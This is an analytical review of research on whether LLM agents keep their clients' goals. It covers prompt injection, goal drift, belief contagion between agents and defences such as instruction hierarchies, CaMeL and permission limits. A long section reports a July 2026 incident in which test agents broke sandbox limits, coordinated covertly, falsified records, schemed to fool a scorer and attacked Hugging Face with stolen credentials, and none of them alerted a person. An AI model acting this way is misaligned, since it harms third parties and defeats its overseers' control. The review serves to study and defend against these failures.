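A harmless enthusiasm for whale welfare spread widely among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5. They wrote software for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, but had no email access. The same model did not adopt a belief in AI supremacy, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model were susceptible to it. Some Gemini agents that adopted the belief abandoned their work and wrote programs to keep it circulating, though seriously harmful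 actions were rare.

To spread widely, a belief has to survive many handovers. If an infected agent convinces each agent it meets with probability *p*, the number of infections grows when it meets more than 1/*p* others, or more than five at *p* = 0.2. Papadopoulos and colleagues followed beliefs through chains of up to ten handovers and found that some stayed mostly intact while others changed. One began as support for American dominance and ended as concern for the Linux systems the agents ran on. So an agent can end up working for a goal that neither its client nor the attacker chose.

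These infections spread poorly when they had to pass through a single intermediary to reach the group, and a short warning in the system prompt made agents almost completely immune. Agents with no task of their own were more susceptible than those that had one.

### Three explanations

Suppose the assistant books a room in Milan after reading a hotel's page. It may have mistaken the page's text for the client's words. It may have known where the text came from but given it more weight than the client's request. Or it may have lost track of the request for Turin after reading a hundred pages about Milan. All three causes lead to the same wrong booking, so to tell them apart an experimenter has to change one factor and hold the others fixed.

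| Explanation | What to change | What should happen if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent mistakes who is asking | How the text sounds, but not its real source or what it asks for | The agent obeys when the text sounds like the client |
| The agent weighs the goals wrongly | Which goal is assigned and which competes with it | The agent abandons one goal more easily than the other, while still able to state what it was told |
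| The agent loses track of the goal | The length and content of the record | The agent departs from its goal without being asked, and a reminder helps |

Ye and colleagues provide the best evidence for mistaken identity. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect which role label a passage had. They used the same training passages under every label, so the probes could learn only how the labels affected that activity. When they put users' messages under the label for tool output, the probes still rated the messages 76 to 88 percent likely to be user text in all four models tested.

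They then made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file, always with the same command but different text around it. The command succeeded 2 percent of the time when the probes rated it least like user text, and 70 percent when they rated it most like user text. Since the command never changed, a preference for leaking the file can't explain the difference. But the probed models were fairly small, so the largest models may distinguish sources of text better.

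There is evidence that programming agents can weigh competing values wrongly. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. Each agent then handled 12 requests in a code base whose comments argued for breaking the rule. When the rule favoured speed, GPT-5 mini always obeyed it at first, but by the ninth request broke it every time. When the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed, GPT-5 mini drifted little from the rule.

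The comments came from the same kind of source in both cases, so confusion about the source would not by itself produce this asymmetry. A second model that read the agent's output found that it had planned the violations, so the agent had not forgotten the rule. The drift did not always favour caution, since Grok Code Fast 1 followed comments urging it to export personal data despite a rule protecting privacy.

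Arike and colleagues ran two checks on whether agents drift because they lose track of the original instruction. They first replaced the profit phase with a single meaningless message of the same length. Drift mostly stayed low, so distance from the original instruction does not explain much. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text. Drift rose with the number of random replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of earlier replies attributed to them. Most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant, but inherited drift fits it well.

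The agents' statements about their goals also help show whether a goal has changed. At the end of the hardest trading test, GPT-4o mini stated the wrong goal in most runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Several of Menon and colleagues' models could identify the right goal but pursued it badly, for example by investing new money correctly while keeping the old stocks. These models failed in choosing the means, not by taking on a new goal, but a portfolio score alone cannot distinguish the two.

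A model that resists one kind of failure may not resist another. Menon and colleagues also tested what models did when a user directly contradicted the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B did next best, yet it was among the models most prone to inherited drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually obeyed the user, although it did well on several of the drift tests.

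*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test that could further separate the causes. The test presents the same prohibited objective, with the same tools and target, either as a direct request or as a task that another agent has already begun. If an agent refuses the request but continues the other agent's work, its opinion of the objective can't explain the difference.

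### Ranking the sources of instructions

One remedy for an agent that obeys the wrong person is to tell it who outranks whom. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed training models to defer to the more privileged instruction when two conflict. A recent version, in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), has five levels, from highest to lowest: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, the individual user's settings, the user's message, and data or tool output.

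Ranking instructions protects motivational autonomy because it determines whose goals the agent may take on, without restricting how the agent pursues them. But under the five-level rule, the model should follow both instructions when they are compatible. An instruction on a hotel page to record a health measurement doesn't conflict with planning a trip to Turin, so the assistant should follow it too. To stay with its client's goal, the agent needs a stricter rule under which material it reads can never add a task.

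The measured benefit depends heavily on the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues report that earlier attackers, trained by trial and error, got past GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 even though both had built-in hierarchies. A related method marks the trusted text so the model pays more attention to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), as few as 1 percent of fixed attacks succeeded against such marking, but more than 95 percent of adaptive attacks did.

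Ranking need not, in principle, reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. But Ye and colleagues warn that in practice models resist mainly by recognising familiar attacks, and that a model that starts treating everything resembling an attack as one will also refuse legitimate requests from its client.

### Separating the plan from untrusted data

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that no model will be dependable enough against a powerful attacker, so the surrounding software has to provide protection. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known attempt. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describe how it works:

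1. A planning model reads the client's request, but no outside material, and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. Ordinary software runs the program step by step.
3. When a step needs information from a web page or an email, a second model reads it and returns a value, such as a price. This model cannot change the plan.
4. The software labels each value with its origin and checks before each action whether the rules allow that value there.

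If a hotel's page contains an instruction to book Milan, it may corrupt the second model's output, but the plan contains no step for booking Milan. CaMeL therefore protects the client's goal and the planner's choice of actions from anyone who writes the pages. This protection reduces the agent's executive autonomy, because once the agent starts reading, it can't revise the plan in light of what it learns, except by taking a branch it wrote in advance.

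AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, allows a rough comparison. *AgentSys* (2026) reports these figures for agents using GPT-4o-mini against fixed attacks:

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| Repeating the client's request | 63.2% | 14.7% |
| CaMeL | Less than half the undefended figure | 0% |

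GPT-4o-mini is weak at writing complete plans, so the loss in performance may be smaller with a better model. On tasks that require operating a computer through its screen, Foerster and colleagues' version retained up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. Its plans were long because they had to allow for things the planner couldn't see. They averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches in AgentDojo, and about half of each plan never ran.

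Fixing the plan doesn't stop false information from passing through it. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attackers corrupted facts that the agent relied on, rather than giving it commands. They succeeded in 49.1 percent of cases against GPT-5.2 without additional defences, 25.0 percent with CaMeL's separation alone, and 23.1 percent when CaMeL also tracked the origin of data. Part of the remaining weakness came from a software fault that lost some of the origin labels. Foerster and colleagues similarly found that misleading screen elements sent the agent down a branch that the attacker preferred. An assistant deceived in this way is still arranging the client's trip to Turin, but an outsider has influenced its choice of hotel.

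### Restating the goal

In the comparison above, repeating the client's request after each piece of outside material halved the success of fixed attacks and reduced completed tasks by only 0.3 percentage points. The repetition leaves the agent free to choose its means, and it should help most when the agent is losing track of its goal. The more emphatic prompts in Arike and colleagues' trading tests worked for the same reason, as did clearer ones in the later study. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini recovered fully from inherited drift only when the prompt stated explicitly that the budget included stocks the agent already held.

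A reminder does little against an attacker who makes a new request look like the client's, because the agent then has two requests that both appear to come from the client. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that adaptive attacks also beat this defence more than 95 percent of the time.

### Limiting permissions

A client can also restrict what the assistant is able to do, whatever goal it has. If the assistant can book hotels in Turin but not send money, an attacker who takes it over can't use it to empty her account. This restriction reduces the assistant's executive autonomy so that replacing its goal does less harm, but it doesn't protect the assistant's motivational autonomy.

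*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested such limits on AgentDojo by inserting the attacker's action directly, as if the model had already complied. Of the attacks that still got through, 78 percent needed the same type of action as the client's own task, as when an assistant that has to send emails for its client also sends one for somebody else. In interactive use, the limits reduced the task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points.

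A common compromise is to ask the client to approve risky actions, which takes her time and limits the agent's freedom. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) therefore counts how many approvals an agent needs for a given number of completed tasks. Agents needed fewer approvals when they tracked where their data came from and took the security rules into account in their planning. For instance, they could avoid an approval by hiding untrusted text from the planning model when the task didn't depend on it.

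### Whether there is a goal to lose

One might object that these agents never had a goal. A language model continues text, and the instruction to cut emissions is part of that text. On Castelfranchi's account, an agent doesn't adopt a goal that somebody writes into it. If so, an injected instruction replaces one outside order with another, and the agent has no motivational autonomy to lose.

The objection is right that an assistant has no motivational autonomy from its client if it must accept every request, and better security won't change that. But the assistant can still have autonomy from a hotel's website, which is what injected instructions test. The programming agents also complicate the claim that everything comes from the prompt, because training had left them with lasting preferences for security or privacy that could outweigh the assigned rule. It is harder to say whether such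 preferences count as goals.

Arike and colleagues avoid that question by adopting the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". They treat the agent as if it had goals because this helps to predict its behaviour, and make no claim about its inner states. The approach has limits. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may miss a goal because it lacks ability, or may behave well in pursuit of another goal. It recommends examining the model's internal representations as well as its actions.

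A client doesn't need to know what an agent wants to ask whether it is faithful to her goal. An agent is faithful if its actions continue to serve her goal despite pressure from other people or its surroundings, and change when she changes the goal. An experimenter can test both conditions by observing what the agent does.

Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B resisted 30 quarters of pressure to abandon the profit goal. But when Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 quarters to assign the opposite goal, both models usually kept making profits. A test of persistence alone would have missed this failure to meet the second condition and rated both models as loyal. An assistant that keeps booking a trip after the client has cancelled it is as unfaithful as one that books the wrong destination.

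Fidelity also requires a definite client. When Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the user instead of the system prompt, Menon and colleagues counted this as a failure, because the developer's instructions rank above the user's. But if the user was the client, she had only changed her mind, and an agent that had adopted her goal should follow her. The developer has to decide in advance whose changes of mind the agent should follow, and for which parts of the task.

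## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: agents that joined an attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing separately began writing to one another. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no person had asked them to. The incident differs from most tests of whether an agent keeps its client's goal, in which researchers or attackers write the text meant to change that goal.

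OpenAI described the events in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which draws on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their text. Most of the records were too long to read, so they analysed them with copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack. They warn that these copies made mistakes and were often biased in favour of the agent whose records they were analysing.

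### The task and the isolation

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, the agent gets a piece of software with a specified flaw, which it has to exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. The instructions prohibited getting the flag any other way. In delegation theory's terms, the client had specified part of the action as well as the result, and left the agent to work out how to exploit the flaw.

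To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no direct internet access, and was not allowed to contact the other agents. But the agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's network that they all shared.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw, and 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents were also unusually reluctant to give up. About 95 percent of those in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

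### From a request for help to an attack

Agents in training runs had been leaving notes for one another in Artifactory since May. On July 4 their activity crashed it, and OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the notes. The hacking tests resumed on July 7.

The next day, an agent concluded that its task was impossible because the program never used the output of the flawed part. It had noticed that other agents were using the same store, so it created a directory there whose name was a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages this way. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

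The agents soon found a way to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer, the program that marks the test, would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check they expected.

One agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the message board. It assigned other agents to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify their own records or tamper with the scorer. Nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents became interested in Hugging Face as part of the same effort, because its private datasets might contain records of earlier tests. Between July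 10 and 13, agents used leaked credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on its servers and copy private data.

Early on July 11, about 20 percent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. The share rose above 90 percent after one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server and another reproduced the result. About 700 agents took part in total. Many agents used the board only before or after the attack, so the other 500 were not necessarily unwilling to join.

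Most of the agents stopped running early on July 12, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on July 19 and connected it to the attack on July 20.

### Why agents joined, and what a refusal looked like

An agent typically got stuck, searched Artifactory for a way around its task and found the board, where it could read other agents' discoveries, requests and assignments. Wijk and colleagues had their analysis agents classify the reasons recorded by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

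| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

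The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely. An agent's written reasoning may also omit things that influenced it, so more than 25 agents may have followed an assignment.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote that hacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

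Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused altogether. It saw that another agent was probably uploading malicious datasets, concluded that the activity was malicious and decided to avoid it. Other agents had similar doubts, but this one stopped because of its doubts. A single case can't show why it acted differently.

Others set narrower limits. One agent found a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's servers and decided not to do either, though it kept using other stolen credentials. Another found it could send email from a compromised account and asked the board whether to write to a dataset's owner. A peer vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the agent that had asked obeyed. The peer was apparently the agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

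None of the agents alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six considered doing so. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to report but did not look for one.

### Three readings of the same behaviour

The agents may have adopted a goal from their peers, or each may have pursued its own assigned goal by means it was not authorized to use. Or common training may have given them all the same goal, so that no agent had to get it from another.

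Each reading predicts different behavior. By Castelfranchi's definition of adoption, an agent that took the goal of getting into Hugging Face's systems from a peer would keep that goal only as long as it believed the peer had it. An agent that used the attack to pass its own test should lose interest once the attack no longer helped. If common training is the whole explanation, an agent would have tried to get in even without knowing what its peers wanted.

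The first two readings can both be true of an agent that adopts a peer's goal because doing so helps it pass. Distinguishing this instrumental adoption from loyalty to the group requires looking at agents that had nothing to gain.

### Helping with nothing to gain

Some agents built "trip-wires", scripts that would send information about the scorer to the board when the scorer checked their work. The agent would have stopped running by then and could not use the information, and a faulty script could make the agent fail. One agent noted that it would never see the result and called the act altruistic. Others tried to shut down their own target programs to test whether easier versions would replace them, although a failed test would almost certainly end their chances of passing. These actions make sense if the agents had adopted their peers' goals, but not if they only wanted to pass their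 own tests.

Many volunteers believed they were sacrificing little, because they had already seen the calculated flag and wrongly expected the scorer to disqualify them for it. One recruiter used this belief to press a reluctant agent to keep its promise, arguing that it had no score left to lose and could save hundreds of others. The agent that had invented the trip-wire put its own result ahead of the group's goal. It estimated that its script had more than a 10 percent chance of spoiling its task, decided that the benefit was too small, and deleted the script.

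*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns that contributed to the incident. In one example, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorised and paused. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. Some agents also stopped considering whether their work helped with their own tasks. One observed that it had started with an exploit challenge and "diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

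But participation rose suddenly on July 11 after a discovery rather than an order. Hundreds of agents joined in response to a message that the attack worked, which a second agent had confirmed. The message influenced them through their beliefs, as in Castelfranchi's double filter. The claim was relevant and credible, and most of the agents that accepted it already had a goal that the attack seemed to serve. The filter would not have stopped them, because it protects an agent's control over its own goals, not the owner of a server that the agent decides to attack.

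### Cheating the scorer

Early reports, such as Fortune (2026) in July, described the agents as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. Their analysis agents judged this to be the main motive of about 60 of the 100 agents in the sample, and judged that about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records.

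The difference between 60 and 30 is weak evidence because the two motives overlap. An agent might want the record of an earlier test either to copy its solution or to see how the scorer had marked it. The agents' situation is stronger evidence, because they could already calculate the flag and didn't need to steal it. Many were also confident that no legitimate solution to their task existed. But the agents still needed a way to get the flag past the inspection they expected.

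This supports the view that the attack was a means to passing the test. The coordinator's behaviour also fits this view. It had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the target programs, and it seemed to lose interest when the agents it sent found no connection. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

The tasks that the agents discussed point the same way. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the board. Task for task, an unsolved one was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there:

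(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Being stuck mattered a great deal to whether an agent took part. Agents with solvable tasks had less reason to look for a way around them. They may also have finished sooner and had less time to find the board, which would fit OpenAI's finding that participation rose with the amount of reasoning an agent did.

Calling a pass the assigned goal is complicated, because OpenAI wanted to know whether an agent could exploit a particular flaw. When the task was impossible, the useful result was a failure, and a faked success would have made the measurement worse. The agents were pursuing a passing score, which is only a sign of the result OpenAI wanted. They exceeded their authority over means if the goal was the score, but if the goal was an honest demonstration, they had already replaced it before they read any message. The boundary between means and goals again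 depends on how one describes what the client delegated, but here the instructions settle it fairly well, because under them a flag obtained in another way would not count.

### What common training explains

When OpenAI replaced Artifactory in early July, it erased the agents' messages and blocked the weakness that had given them administrator access. Within two days of the tests resuming, new agents had a working message board again, now written in directory names instead of files. They could not have got the idea from the erased messages. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. Earlier, in May, an agent in a training run had used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file, because it reasoned that its exercise might have come from Hugging Face.

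OpenAI found a plausible source for these habits in the research model's training. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but exploited the test setup to copy the original and earned a reward. Another had to set the time on a social media post, found no button for it, and gave itself control of the computer to make the change, which also earned a reward. Such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit spread from legitimate training in teamwork.

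The agents' shared training explains why so many of them responded alike, but not when they responded, because they had the same training on July 9, when almost none of them were attacking Hugging Face. It also doesn't explain why the board was so full of unsolved tasks. Training seems to have made the agents ready to cheat and to cooperate, and a hard task and a promising message then led them to do so. On this evidence, most joined to pass their own tests, using what their peers had discovered, while a smaller number worked for the group at some risk to themselves.

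The causal role of training remains the least certain part of the account, because Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not cover it. The Decoder reported that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. An experiment could help by giving the same model either a solvable or an impossible task, along with a board that was empty, contained only discoveries, or contained only requests. If agents joined in after seeing only discoveries, they would not have needed to adopt anyone's goal. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model, and OpenAI told them it had also withdrawn the model from its own researchers.

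### Different failures, different remedies

OpenAI's first measures were broad. On July 20, it blocked ExploitGym from running and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used to send messages. It later removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It also delayed training runs for its most advanced models.

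The longer-term measures address different causes.

| Suspected cause | OpenAI's response | What the response leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Agents pursue their own tasks by unauthorised means | Stronger sandboxes and several independent limits on network access | The wish to pass at any price |
| Agents take on goals from their peers | Isolating or removing shared services, and training agents to resist messages from unverified channels | Agents that break out alone |
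| Training rewards cheating and secret cooperation | Rewards that discourage both, and thresholds for intervening during training | Existing models, and cheating that the rewards miss |

A limit on means has to hold even when the agent wants to get around it. The agents were told to use only the specified flaw, but they broke that limit and spent days planning how to hide it. Instructions can still help. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents compromised outside infrastructure less than 1% as often when they ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of its coding product, Codex. Because both changed together, the result doesn't show how much the prompt contributed. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave 7 attackers out of 700, and it took only one agent to find the credentials.

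Limits on messages would have made the attack much harder, because the agents built on one another's discoveries. But closing one channel in early July led them to open another. Agents can also leave behind things that other agents can use, without sending any messages. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. A ban on messages would also have blocked the veto on emailing the dataset's owner, but few people would keep the board for that reason alone.

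Changes in training could remove the motive, but OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to separate cheating from the shortcuts people often want an agent to find. If training penalises only the cheating that graders notice, it may favour agents that hide it better. These agents were already trying to fool the scorer, although Wijk and colleagues found little sign that they were trying to fool people.

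Another remedy would be to let agents hand back tasks they believe are impossible. OpenAI names difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as a key driver of the incident. A node in Smith's Contract Net can decline work by not bidding, but an ExploitGym agent could get no credit for showing that its task had no solution. If such credit had been available, many of these agents would have had less reason to look for the board. However, agents might then abandon hard but solvable tasks, which would spoil a test of their maximum ability. The closest item in OpenAI's plan is training models to be more honest about their uncertainty and failures.

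Monitoring is useful whatever the cause. OpenAI has extended automatic checks of agents' written reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

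*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. In late May, a team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI's new response plan therefore also has to settle who can order a pause and which kinds of behaviour require one.
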